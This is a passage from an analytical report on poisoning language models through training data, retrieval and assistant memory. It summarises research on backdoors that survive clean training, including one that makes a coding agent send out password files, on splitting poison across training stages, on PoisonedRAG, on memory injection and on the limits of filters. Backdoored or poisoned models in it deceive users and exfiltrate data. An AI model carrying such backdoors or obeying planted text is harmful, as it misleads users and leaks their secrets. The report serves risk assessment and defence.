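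Developers have since used the same effect to improve models. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's fellows programme. Two models adopted different values after identical alignment fine-tuning because they had first trained on different documents about how each was supposed to behave.

Thomson Reuters trains in a similar order. Planted documents might therefore influence what a model learns from later training data that is entirely clean.

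Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) report that a model trained on a small number of documents scored 77% on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, while a model trained on instructions and answers scored 40%. They also report that the document-trained model showed more concern for humans and no loss of ability. The 37-point gap is between two ways of training, so it doesn't show how much the documents changed the model from its starting point. Brazilek and Tidmarsh also released the test themselves.

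These researchers chose the training data and were trying to change the model. An attacker with a wiki account controls much less, and a knowledge base contains many other documents that influence the model in different ways. A firm's files may also include honest complaints about its AI assistant, whose writers describe bad conduct without intending to teach it to the model.

### Narrow training with broad effects

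Training on one narrow task can also change how a model behaves elsewhere. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which it answered coding requests with insecure code and did not mention the flaws. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers to some questions unrelated to code. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for teaching, so the flawed code alone did not cause it.

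Training Qwen3-8B on old bird names made it write like someone from the nineteenth century, which is a harmless example of the same effect. Both experiments used pairs of prompts and answers, so they are more relevant to a firm that fine-tunes on support tickets than to one that continues pre-training on manuals.

The effect can weaken as questions become less related to the training material. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, models trained on liberal or conservative conversations showed less political slant on such questions, but the slant still affected their results on a separate test of gender bias. A firm that tested its support assistant only on questions about pumps could miss this kind of change.

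## Does the effect survive the next update?

The pump manufacturer releases a newly trained model every quarter, so a poisoned behaviour lasts longer than a quarter only if it survives further training. Whether it can survive depends on which model each round of training starts from.

### Restarting and continuing

If the firm restarts training each quarter from the same open-weight model, a false page affects only the models trained on snapshots that include it. An attacker who wants the effect to last a year must therefore keep the page up through four snapshots.

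If the firm continues from last quarter's model, what the model learned from a deleted page fades only as fast as later training happens to wear it away. Let r be the share of the attack success rate that each clean update leaves. After n clean updates,

attack success rate = original rate × rⁿ

Suppose r is 80%, a figure invented for illustration. After a year of four updates, 0.8⁴ = 41% of the original rate would remain. Over all quarters, the attacker would get the equivalent of 91 / (1 − 0.8) = 455 days at full strength, compared with 91 days if the firm restarted.

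Restarting from the original model doesn't always remove the effect of a deleted page. A firm that rewrites its documents into synthetic training text, as Thomson Reuters does, might reuse last quarter's copies, including those made from the deleted page. An AI agent running on the poisoned model might have repeated the false statement in meeting notes or a ticket reply, which then go into the next snapshot of the documents. And if somebody poisoned the open-weight model before the firm downloaded it, every restart brings the poison back.

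Restarting would cost the pump manufacturer only about $113 in computing each quarter, so only firms with far more text, such as Thomson Reuters, have a financial reason to continue from an old model.

### How fast clean training weakens a backdoor

The Pythia experiments in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* give some idea of how quickly a backdoor fades. Souly and colleagues trained the model to switch from English to German nearly every time the trigger appeared, then continued training it on clean text for at least 1,700 more updates. The attack success rate fell slowly, and it fell unevenly across three versions of the model that had learned the backdoor from different mixtures of clean and poisoned text. One version lost the behaviour faster than another at first, but had kept more of it after 3,000 updates. With only three versions to compare,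 the team drew no conclusion about what makes a backdoor last.

For the pump manufacturer, 1,700 updates is a lot of training. At about 2.1 million tokens each, they come to 3.6 billion tokens, or 71 of the firm's snapshots. If the firm trained once through each snapshot with batches of that size, it would take almost 18 years to reach 1,700 updates. Smaller batches or repeated passes would shorten this by giving more updates per snapshot. Thomson's 200 billion tokens are 56 times as much text as the 1,700 updates cover, so a single round of training there might do far more to wear away an old backdoor.

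In a separate run, Souly and colleagues poisoned five batches near the end of Pythia's original training, then finished it on clean text. The attack success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the amount of clean training, so each tenfold increase removed about the same number of percentage points. Such a curve drops early and then flattens, so a firm that saw a large improvement after one update could not count on the next few to remove the rest of the effect. The table compares this curve with the constant 80% used above. The figures in both columns are invented, and both fall from 100% to 80% after the first update.

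| Clean updates | Each update keeps 80% | Logarithmic decline (20 points for each tenfold increase) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 64% | 74% |
| 4 | 41% | 68% |
| 10 | 11% | 60% |

Clean training also made the backdoor harder to find. Just after poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German on text that only resembled the trigger, and a tester might have noticed this by chance. These false alarms quickly became rare during clean training, while the backdoor faded slowly.

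Fine-tuning on clean data eventually worked better. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on all the poisoned examples first, then on harmless ones. After 100,000 harmless examples, the attack success rate was close to zero, however many poisoned ones the model had seen. The pump manufacturer has 30,000 support tickets, so it would need more than three passes through them to reach 100,000 examples.

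Far fewer examples were enough when they targeted the poisoned behaviour directly. The team poisoned versions of GPT-3.5-turbo to answer in German, then trained them on German questions with English answers. A hundred of these examples cut the attack success rate to below 30%. On Pythia, 2,000 examples brought it almost to zero. The examples didn't need to contain the trigger, but whoever wrote them had to know that unwanted German was the problem. A firm that doesn't know what an attacker has planted can't choose its examples so well.

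False facts may be easier to correct because once somebody notices the wrong service interval, they know what the model should say instead. If the firm continues training from an old model, it may do better to replace a false page with a true one than only to delete it, so that the next round of training includes text that contradicts the error. This is an inference from experiments on backdoors, and a single corrected page may be too little for the model to learn from.

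### From poisoned pre-training to a finished assistant

Before researchers knew how few documents poisoning takes, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether its effects survive later training. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, they poisoned 0.1% of the pre-training text of models with up to 7 billion parameters. According to Souly and colleagues, backdoors that produced gibberish survived supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation, but backdoors that made the model comply with harmful requests mostly did not. One plausible reason is that safety training directly targets harmful compliance but has little to do with gibberish.

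In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) used fine-tuning to put backdoors into models from Anthropic's Claude family, then gave the models standard safety training. The backdoors survived, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden passage before answering. Supervised fine-tuning removed them more effectively than the other methods, especially from smaller models. Souly and colleagues describe the overall evidence as inconclusive, partly because this experiment did not introduce the backdoors during pre-training.

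The later experiment in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* followed poisoned models through three stages of training on clean data. When the trigger was ordinary text, the attack on the largest model succeeded on 92.0% of prompts after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after direct preference optimisation and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. When it was a rare string, the rates were 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%. Less of the effect remained in smaller models. At the end of training, the attack with ordinary text succeeded on 51.9% of prompts for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 13.1% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model.

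These figures count one success in 32 attempts as enough, so they could stay high even if the success rate per attempt fell. If that rate fell from 50% to 20%, at least one of 32 attempts would still succeed more than 99.9% of the time. The 92.7% is compatible with an average success rate of about 8% per attempt.

The attack success rate was low immediately after pre-training and rose during clean fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues explain that the model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests and issues commands, so it couldn't display the poisoned behaviour. An organisation that tested its model after continued pre-training and found nothing might need to test it again after fine-tuning, even if the fine-tuning data was clean.

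### Models that arrive with a backdoor

In other experiments on persistence, the attacker trains a backdoor into a model and then gives the model to someone else. That attacker has much more control than one who edits a wiki. The results are still relevant to the pump manufacturer, because it starts from a model that another organisation trained, and because the experiments show how clean fine-tuning affects an existing backdoor.

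*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The models judged whether text was positive or negative, and the backdoor made them refuse to answer. A user then fine-tuned them on clean examples of the same task. When the attacker had used ordinary data poisoning, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 70% on the smallest model, from 87% to 4% on another and from 46% to zero on the largest. In the earlier formula, r was 70%, about 5% and zero.

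Cui and colleagues also built a backdoor to survive later training. It still worked 100% of the time after the same clean-up, and 99% to 100% of the time after a further round of training on programming and mathematics. Someone who only contributes documents could not have used this method as tested, because it involved access to the model before release.

In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that fix software. Their backdoor made the agent send a file of passwords to an outside server. It worked in every test at the time the attacker handed over the model. The developer then gave the model 3,000 updates of clean fine-tuning, followed by reinforcement learning on programming tasks. The researchers repeated the experiment with a version of the backdoor that the attacker had strengthened to make it last.

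| Model size | Ordinary backdoor after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Strengthened backdoor after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning greatly weakened the backdoor, and reinforcement learning had little further effect. The reward depended on fixing the software, so this stage didn't specifically discourage stealing passwords. Each percentage comes from 100 test cases. When the trigger appeared earlier in the agent's work, the attack success rate on the 30-billion-parameter model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Zhan and colleagues don't know why, or whether it would happen again.

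How much of the ordinary backdoor survived also varied with the data. In earlier experiments that divided the examples differently, fine-tuning left an attack success rate of 40% on the 7-billion-parameter model and 49% on the 3-billion one, instead of 20% and 8%. Since the results differ this much between two versions of one experiment, there is no reason to expect a single value of r to hold for every organisation.

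Backdoors that the model had learned more firmly also survived better. Zhan and colleagues made variants of the 7-billion-parameter model with weaker and stronger backdoors and gave them all the same clean fine-tuning. Afterwards, the attack still succeeded 23% of the time on the weakest variant and up to 95% of the time on the strongest. So a test just after poisoning doesn't show how long the backdoor will last, even if it triggers the behaviour on nearly every try.

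The same team tried to remove the remaining 20% from the 7-billion-parameter model with more clean fine-tuning. The first 3,000 updates had already covered the developer's 5,000 examples almost five times. Another 3,100 updates on those examples reduced the rate only to 17%, and it was still 16% after 800 more. When the researchers switched to 4,871 new examples, the rate fell to 2% after 3,100 updates. They caution that the new examples recorded failed attempts at the programming tasks, whereas the original ones recorded successful attempts, and that this branch had more training than the one it is compared with.

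If new data made the difference, four quarterly updates that each continue from the old model might weaken a backdoor less than four rounds on unfamiliar text would. Most of the pump manufacturer's 100,000 documents will be the same from one quarter to the next, so each update is closer to repeating old examples than to training on new ones. This is an inference from programming records to company documents, and neither experiment tested it.

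### Protecting old knowledge can protect a backdoor

Organisations that keep training the same model usually try to prevent it from forgetting what it learned earlier. One method, called replay, mixes examples from earlier training into each new round. Another freezes some of the weights so that new training can't change them. Cui and colleagues tested both methods on their largest model, using the backdoor they had designed to persist through further training. They fine-tuned the model on programming and mathematics, then measured how well the backdoor still worked and how accurately the model performed its original task of classifying text as positive or negative.

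| Method during the new training | Attack success rate | Accuracy on the original task | Accuracy on programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 81% | 46% |
| Replay | 100% | 88% | 46% |
| Freezing some weights | 100% | 95% | 10% |

The replayed examples were all clean, so replay did not reintroduce any poison. The team suggests that this backdoor is closely tied to the original task, so anything that preserves the model's skill at the task also preserves the backdoor. Freezing preserved both most thoroughly but left the model unable to learn much programming.

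Replay did not preserve a backdoor planted by ordinary data poisoning. In the same paper's main experiment, which also used replay, that backdoor's final success rate was zero on the largest model and 2% on another. The clean-up round had already removed nearly all of it from those two models. Replay may therefore matter mostly for a backdoor strong enough to survive until replay begins, and the experiment can't show whether one planted through documents would be strong enough.

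More simply, a firm could also preserve poison by replaying documents from old snapshots, which may still include a page that staff removed from the wiki a year ago. To remove a file fully, the firm would also have to delete it from every old snapshot it still trains on.

### Poison in two instalments

A backdoor may leave traces in a model even after clean training reduces the attack success rate to zero. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for such traces by poisoning two successive stages of training. The first stage was supervised fine-tuning on 24,500 examples, 4,500 of which taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of those refusals (2%) made the model comply with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger.

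The second stage trained the model on pairs of answers. With clean pairs, the attack success rate fell to nearly zero on all four models, which had between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. Anyone testing the result would have concluded that the backdoor was gone. But when the team also poisoned a small share of the pairs, using the same trigger, it came back. These are the results for the smallest model with direct preference optimisation:

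| Refusal examples poisoned in fine-tuning | Answer pairs poisoned in the next stage | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

The 0.5% in the third row is only about 23 examples. Sanderson and colleagues use this row to argue that an attacker does better by splitting a fixed total of 1.5% between stages than by using it all in one. But the percentages refer to two different datasets, so an equal total doesn't mean an equal number of examples. The last row also shows that splitting doesn't always help, since a larger total worked less well when most of it went into the first stage. Poisoning the second stage alone was also harmful, at 92.8%.

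The evidence is stronger when reinforcement learning from human preferences replaces direct preference optimisation. Poisoning 2% of the refusals then had almost no effect after clean later training, nor did poisoning 5% of the preference data alone. Doing both restored the backdoor in the larger models but not in the smallest. Testing each dataset's effect separately would therefore have missed the attack.

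The poisoned stages need to share a trigger to reinforce each other. When Sanderson and colleagues gave the two stages different triggers, as two unrelated attackers might, each trigger had a separate effect, and the later one dominated when both were present. When they put clean direct preference optimisation between the poisoned fine-tuning and the poisoned reinforcement learning, the backdoor was too weak by the last stage for the new poison to revive it.

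Sanderson and colleagues studied stages in the making of one model, so applying their result to repeated updates is an inference, though it follows the same logic. If the pump manufacturer continues training from its old model, an attacker could plant some documents in one quarter and more in the next, and each quarter's model might pass its tests until the last batch arrives. The simple backdoor that took 250 documents in pre-training would need about 63 a quarter for a year, or one in every 1,600 of the firm's documents, provided that the effects add up and the early ones don't fade. A clean quarter might break the sequence, as the clean middle stage did in the experiment.

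Restarting would remove this option, because all the poison would have to be in the same cycle. An attacker could still split the poison between the stages of that cycle. For example, a firm that continues pre-training on its wiki and then trains on staff ratings has two stages, and one employee may be able to contribute to both.

### One bad round in a sequence

An attacker who wants general damage may need to poison only one round. In *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-free Continual Learning*, Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) studied systems that learn a series of tasks without keeping old examples for replay, and poisoned just one task. They used common image corruptions as the poison, so the systems learned from pictures rather than text.

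Pawlak and colleagues report that the systems became worse at tasks they had already learned and less able to learn new ones. If something similar happened to a firm that keeps training its old model, one bad snapshot could hamper later rounds of training on good documents. This may not happen in language models, however, and a model that had become worse at everything would be easy to notice. The firm could then go back to an earlier version, if it had kept one.

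Their defence tries to identify the poisoned task from its task vector, the difference between the model's weights before and after training on that task. This is w₁ − w₀ from the formula for merging Thomson's weights, calculated for every weight in the model. A firm that keeps each quarter's model could calculate the same difference for each quarter and check whether any stands out. Corrupting the images of a whole task presumably changes the weights much more than poisoning a few hundred pages among 100,000, so the method might detect that kind of corruption but miss a backdoor.

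*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* models poisoning as a zero-sum game between attacker and defender, and proves that under some conditions no defence succeeds. The proof covers methods that limit forgetting by penalising changes to what the model has already learned. It therefore applies to a firm that updates its old model this way, but not to one that restarts each quarter.

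## Would an attacker gain more by poisoning training than by poisoning retrieval?

Suppose a dishonest employee wants the pump manufacturer's assistant to give the wrong service interval for a pump. Poisoning the training data could take months to work. But if the assistant also retrieves pages from the wiki, a false page can influence its answers as soon as the search index updates. Poisoning training then makes sense only if it offers the attacker something that poisoning retrieval doesn't.

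### How a planted page reaches an answer

A planted page has to get through two stages. The search system must return it for the question, and the model must then adopt its claim. Typically, the search system turns the question and every document into lists of numbers, scores how similar they are, and puts the k best-scoring documents into the prompt. For a single planted page,

attack success rate = share of questions for which the search returns the page × share of those on which the model adopts its claim

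In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) planted five false texts for each targeted question in collections of 2.7 million to 8.8 million documents. Their attacker could not see the collection or query the search system or the language model. Eight language models of the time, including GPT-4, still gave the false answer to between 88% and 99% of the questions, depending on the model and the collection.

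They also tested texts suited to only one of the stages. In a collection of Wikipedia text, texts that the search always returned but that made no false claim produced the wrong answer to only 3% of questions. Texts that stated the false answer but had nothing added to help the search find them made up 48% of the results and produced the wrong answer to 69% of questions. In a second collection, plain false texts made up 99% of the results and succeeded every time. An employee who writes a false page about the right pump might therefore need no technical skill.

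The system in these experiments put five retrieved texts into the prompt, so the five planted texts could fill every place. When Zou and colleagues increased the number of retrieved texts above five, genuine texts took the extra places and the success rate fell. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes the attack as effective only when more of the retrieved texts are poisoned than contain the correct answer.

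Five false pages could be enough to poison retrieval, even alongside 1,000 true ones, if they ranked above all the others. In training, false pages compete with every true page in the snapshot.

### One document

Later attacks used a single document per question. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) made four small open-weight models give the false answer to between 61% and 91% of questions. However, two of its three document collections had only 115 to 200 genuine passages for 100 questions, so a planted document competed with only one or two passages on its subject. The third collection had 9,139 passages and the lowest success rate, 61% to 63%.

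*Poisoning the corpora of protein design systems during pre-training and retrieval* (2026) found that the size of the collection also mattered. The protein design software it studied searched 712,248 records, many of them near-duplicates. Planted records appeared in the results more often as the researchers reduced the number of genuine ones. If a firm has only three pages about a discontinued pump, there are few genuine pages to keep a false one out of the results.

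Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, planted one passage for each of 200 questions and used a second model to judge whether the answers endorsed the false claim. Answers from Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model from 2024, endorsed it on 35 of 100 questions in one set and 42 of 100 in the other. The usual scoring method, which looks for the false answer anywhere in the text, gave 60 for the first set. That method also counts answers that mention the false claim to reject it, so some published success rates may be too high.

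A single document can also mislead newer models. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected official advice that was once correct, such as a medical recommendation later withdrawn. They put one outdated statement into the prompt and counted only questions that the model had answered correctly without it. GPT-5.5 then got 74 of 83 medical questions wrong. It did better in other fields, missing 12 of 46 questions on law, 2 of 18 on software and 2 of 15 on platform policies, though these samples are small.

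Nobody wrote these documents to deceive, and the researchers put them straight into the prompt, so the experiment tests only the second stage. The prompt's wording also matters a lot. On medical questions, an outdated document misled small Llama and Qwen models 30% and 37% of the time when the prompt didn't say how to use it. When the prompt instructed them to follow the document over what they had learned in training, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. An organisation has good reason to give its assistant that kind of instruction, because its documents are a better source on its own pumps than the model's training, but the instruction makes the assistant easier to mislead.

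### How well filters work

A retrieval system can check documents before they reach the model. Dahal and Xiong tested TrustRAG, which filters retrieved passages and then tries to resolve conflicts between them. It cut the number of endorsed false claims from 35 to 11 in one question set and from 42 to 7 in the other. Just warning the model about unreliable evidence raised the number to 61 and 55. The judging model was unsure about roughly 10 answers in the first set, both with and without TrustRAG, so the true figures could be somewhat higher.

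They also tested a detector that looks for unusual search scores. It stopped 59 of 60 answers containing the false claim when one of the five retrieved passages was poisoned, but none when all five were, presumably because no passage's score then stood out from the others.

Published results for such filters may be too optimistic. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, reviewed 21 evaluations and found that at least 8 used poisoned test documents with the same giveaway, left by the way researchers had generated them. When they removed the giveaway, the share of poisoned documents that one filter missed rose from 19% to 76%, and the search still returned 93% of those documents.

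Twelve of the 21 evaluations didn't report how many genuine documents the filter rejected at the setting it would use in practice. A filter can catch all the poison by rejecting everything, so its detection rate means little without that figure. In tests by Kumar and Sahaym, TrustRAG's first stage wrongly flagged about 24% of genuine documents. At that rate, the pump manufacturer could lose about one relevant page in four.

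### Assistants that keep notes

Some assistants save notes about their users, such as a preferred supplier or file format, and add those notes to the prompt in later conversations. In memory poisoning, an attacker gets the assistant to save a false note. The attacker may do this through prompt injection, by hiding an instruction in a document or web page that the user asks the assistant to read. The model's weights stay the same, but the note can influence answers long after the user has closed the document.

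In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested six recent models with 700 combinations of a document and a false note. When the note was about the user's preferences and beliefs, GPT-5.5 saved it 99.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved it 64.2% of the time. When the note was meant to change what an agent does, such as how it handles files, the rates were 91.5% for GPT-5.5 and 6.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The team had refined this attack automatically. A simpler attack from earlier work, tested with notes about preferences and beliefs, succeeded 4.2% of the time on GPT-5.5 and never on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

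A saved note does nothing until the assistant uses it. When a later conversation concerned a related subject, the memory system retrieved GPT-5.5's false notes about preferences 92% of the time, and the model's behaviour then reflected them 54% of the time. Multiplying the three rates gives a rough overall figure:

0.998 × 0.92 × 0.54 ≈ 0.50, or 50%

Pulipaka and colleagues found an overall rate of 41% to 74% across the six models for notes about preferences and beliefs, and 3% to 66% for notes about an agent's actions. The rate never exceeded 5% when the later conversation was about something else.

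The team also tried some of the attacks on the public ChatGPT and Claude websites, and each saved 24 of 25 false notes. They had picked attacks that already worked in the laboratory, so this shows that the problem exists in real products but not how often an attack would succeed. Stricter instructions about what to remember cut the rate at which GPT-5.5 saved false notes about preferences to 1.2%. Adapting the attack to those instructions raised the rate to 15.2% on GPT-5.5, and from 6.2% to 64.6% on Kimi-K2.6.

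A separate benchmark, *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), found an average attack success rate of about 50% across two agents. Agents that read and wrote memory more readily were easier to poison, and existing defences against prompt injection gave only partial protection.

Companies have already tried to plant recommendations in AI assistants' memory. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported that its security researchers had found 50 such attempts by 31 companies in 60 days of links from email traffic. The links were behind buttons that offered to summarise a page with AI. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a ready-made request to summarise the page and to remember the company as, for example, a trusted source. All the companies were legitimate businesses, and free software made the buttons easy to add.

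Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure how many worked. It notes that results varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several reported cases in its own Copilot. The report illustrates the delay with an invented finance chief who clicks such a button and, weeks later, gets a biased recommendation for a cloud supplier. Pulipaka and colleagues tested new conversations without waiting weeks, but a saved note should not weaken with time unless the system removes old notes.

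### The three routes compared

| | Training | Retrieval | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access needed** | Write text into a source that the organisation trains on, before the snapshot | Write text into a source that the assistant searches | Get the assistant to read a text, or the user to click a link |
| **Delay** | Weeks or months | Until the search index updates | Until a later conversation on a related subject |
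| **Certainty of effect** | Low with a few documents | High if the search returns the page and few genuine pages contradict it | Varies widely between assistants |
| **Who is affected** | Potentially everyone who uses the model | People whose questions bring up the page | Usually one user |
| **Traces left** | The page history and the snapshot, if the firm keeps them, but nothing beside the answer | The page, its history and often a link beside the answer | A saved note, which users can often view |
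| **What deleting the file achieves** | Keeps it out of the next snapshot but leaves the current model unchanged | Stops the effect once the index updates | Nothing, if the assistant has already saved the note |

As with training, deleting the original document doesn't undo the damage to memory. But memory is much easier to repair, because a user can open the list of saved notes and delete the false one, whereas nobody can find and delete a single false statement in a model's weights.

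### What an attacker gains from training

A poisoned training document can keep affecting answers after it has been deleted, and the assistant doesn't cite it as a source. With retrieval, an employee who doubts an answer can often check the page it came from. Researchers are also developing ways to trace a false answer to the retrieved text that caused it, as in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026). If a system both trains on documents and retrieves them, the assistant might show a genuine page beside a false answer that it learned in training.

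However, the genuine page would often correct the answer. In the experiments by Ahmed and colleagues, four open-weight models followed an up-to-date document in 97% to 100% of trials. Nobody had poisoned those models, but the result suggests that a model trained on a false service interval would usually still give the right one if the search returned it. Retrieval is less likely to correct a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code, because the wiki probably has no page that contradicts it. If an assistant has good retrieval, poisoning its training is therefore more useful for planting behaviours than for planting false facts.

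**Access to restricted documents.** Training can also spread the contents of a file to people who aren't allowed to open it. A retrieval system can check who is asking and search only the files that person may see, but a model's weights aren't divided by access permission. Suppose an attacker can edit a folder that only 12 of the pump manufacturer's 800 staff can open. A false page in that folder can directly mislead at most those 12 people if the search respects permissions, but it could influence the answers that all 800 get if the firm trains on the folder.

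The same thing can happen to genuine content without an attacker. A model that has memorised a salary or an unannounced product might reveal it to someone who couldn't open the file. An organisation could use a permissions record like the one in Copilot Tuning's snapshots to restrict the model to people who may open every file it was trained on, but the more folders the model is trained on, the fewer people will qualify.

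Retrieval can leak restricted content too if the search index ignores permissions or an AI agent copies a private document onto an open page. Staff can fix the index or delete the page, but a model that has learned the content may need retraining.

### What it costs the attacker

Patience is the obvious cost, but even the longer life of a training attack can be less of an advantage than it seems. A false page put up on a random day for d days (fewer than 91) has a d/91 chance of being in a quarterly snapshot, and a model that learns it stays in use for 91 days. On average, the effect lasts

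(d / 91) × 91 = d days

This is also roughly how long the page would affect retrieval. A page that stays up for a week gives the attacker an average of seven days through either training or retrieval. But the training figure assumes that the model always learns the page. If the chance of that is one in ten, the training average falls to 0.7 days.

An attacker gains more by poisoning training if they know the snapshot date, because one day on the wiki could then produce 91 days of false answers. They also gain more if the firm keeps training its old model. If each clean update leaves 80% of the effect, as in the earlier illustration, one poisoned snapshot produces the equivalent of 455 days of false answers, so the average rises to five times d.

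A model's failure to learn from a few documents is a serious problem for an attacker who poisons training. Retrieval attacks worked with one to five documents per question, whereas planting a simple backdoor in pre-training took more than 100 and teaching a large model a false fact typically took thousands. An attacker who can add only a few ordinary wiki pages is therefore much more likely to succeed by poisoning retrieval than by poisoning training.

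An attacker who poisons training also gets little feedback. An employee who poisons retrieval can ask the assistant a question, see whether the false page changed the answer and rewrite the page the same afternoon. An employee who poisons training sees only one result each quarter. If the new model gives the right answer, the employee can't tell whether the firm left the page out of the training data, the model failed to learn it or later training removed the effect. An attacker who is a customer, and can file support tickets but can't use the internal assistant, gets no feedback.

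### Which is the larger risk?

For most organisations today, retrieval is the larger risk. More of them probably retrieve from their documents than train on them. Poisoning retrieval also takes fewer documents and works sooner, and the attacker can correct it when it fails. An attacker who wants a wrong answer to one question has little reason to wait for a training run. Even at a firm that does both, such as the pump manufacturer, the employee with the false service interval would do better to poison retrieval.

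Training still deserves separate attention because deleting the page, showing the source beside the answer and checking the reader's permissions can limit retrieval attacks but don't change what a model has already learned. An attacker might reasonably choose training if they want a hidden behaviour rather than a wrong fact and can plant hundreds of documents before a known snapshot date, or if their target uses a trained model without retrieval.

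An attacker can sometimes poison both retrieval and training with the same page. If a page planted to mislead the search is still on the wiki when the firm takes a training snapshot, the firm will train on it too, with no further work by the attacker. A single page will probably have little effect on the weights, but a firm that finds a large batch of planted pages needs to delete them from the wiki and check which snapshots include them.

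## Has this happened outside the laboratory?

There appears to be no confirmed public case of anyone poisoning a deployed language model through an organisation's own documents. The closest thing to an official list is *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the US research organisation MITRE still updates. Of its first 40 cases, 11 are real incidents and 29 are exercises, mostly demonstrations by researchers. Only two of the incidents involved data poisoning, neither through an organisation's documents. PromptRiskDB's *Poison Training Data*, drawn from a 2026 copy of the catalogue, lists the same two incidents, plus one exercise.

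CSO Online's *Poisoned truth* (2026), an article for security managers, also found "very few confirmed public examples" of large-scale poisoning at companies. Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told CSO Online that most known examples are demonstrations. Patrick Fussell, who runs simulated attacks for IBM, said the concern is stronger in academic studies than in public reports of incidents. These sources don't cover everything, and all of them could miss a case from late 2026.

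Researchers have attacked AI systems through organisations' messages and tickets, but these attacks did not involve training a model. In 2024, the security firm Zenity sent an email containing false bank details to a user of Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot could then retrieve the email and give those details to somebody preparing a payment. MITRE also lists demonstrations that used a message in a public Slack channel and a support ticket.

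### Tay and VirusTotal

In March 2016, Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that talked to people on Twitter and used those conversations as training data. Users of the forum 4chan organised a campaign in which they sent it racist and abusive messages and used a command that made it repeat whatever they wrote. According to MITRE, Tay then began to use similar language with people who had not provoked it. Microsoft shut Tay down within 24 hours and apologised.

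Anyone with a Twitter account could take part, and the result was public. How much Tay learned is less certain, because a chatbot can repeat a message on command without any change to its weights, and MITRE doesn't say how many of the offensive posts were repetitions or how the training worked. Tay also absorbed new text within hours of launch, whereas the pump manufacturer would have three weeks to notice that its assistant had started insulting people.

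The second incident, which MITRE dates to 2020, is more like training on support tickets. People upload suspicious files to a service called VirusTotal, and security companies use the uploads to improve their malware detectors. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual number of reports of one ransomware family. Somebody had used software to produce many variants of a single file and uploaded them within a short time. The variants shared between 74% and 98% of their code, and all had the same compile time. Many didn't run, but several companies' products still classified them as ransomware.

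MITRE concludes that the variants poisoned the data used to train these detectors. The published details show that misleading files got into a shared collection, but they are weaker evidence that the detectors learned from them. The variants resembled the original so closely that a detector might have recognised them without training on them. MITRE reports no comparison of a detector before and after training on the variants, and no rise in false alarms on ordinary files. Nobody has identified the uploader or established a motive.

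Spam filters also learn from material that outsiders send, and researchers were poisoning them in experiments by 2004. Oracle's *What Is AI Poisoning?* mentions an attack that trained a spam filter to misclassify email, but lists it among demonstrations by security firms.

### Attacks that were something else

Some lists of real attacks include research. A memo from an Israeli security institute, INSS (2026), lists the 2023 study of Wikipedia and LAION by Carlini and colleagues among its prominent real-world cases, alongside Tay. The researchers in that study didn't poison anything.

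The security company Trend Micro describes one of its submissions to ATLAS as based on "a real-world data poisoning attack", but MITRE classifies it as an exercise. Trend Micro's researchers found more than 8,000 private stores of packaged software exposed on the internet, holding over 1,000 AI models. About 70% of the stores let outsiders change the contents. An attacker could have replaced a model, which would have been model poisoning, but MITRE's summary doesn't mention anyone doing so.

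CrowdStrike, another security company, told CSO Online that it had caught data poisoning "in the wild". In its example, an attacker expected a security analyst to paste a malicious script into an AI assistant and ask what the script did, so the attacker included a line telling the assistant there was nothing to see. This is prompt injection rather than data poisoning, because no model trains on the line.

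BetaNews' *One in four organizations victims of AI data poisoning* reports a far higher count. The compliance software company IO surveyed more than 3,000 security managers in the UK and the US, and 26% of them, or about 780, said their organisation had suffered data poisoning in the past year. That is hard to reconcile with how few organisations seem to train models at all. Some respondents may have been thinking of prompt injection, poisoned retrieval or plain bad data. IO also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells products to security managers who are worried about attacks. The survey is better evidence of how loosely people use the term than of how often poisoning has changed a model's weights.

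### The Pravda network

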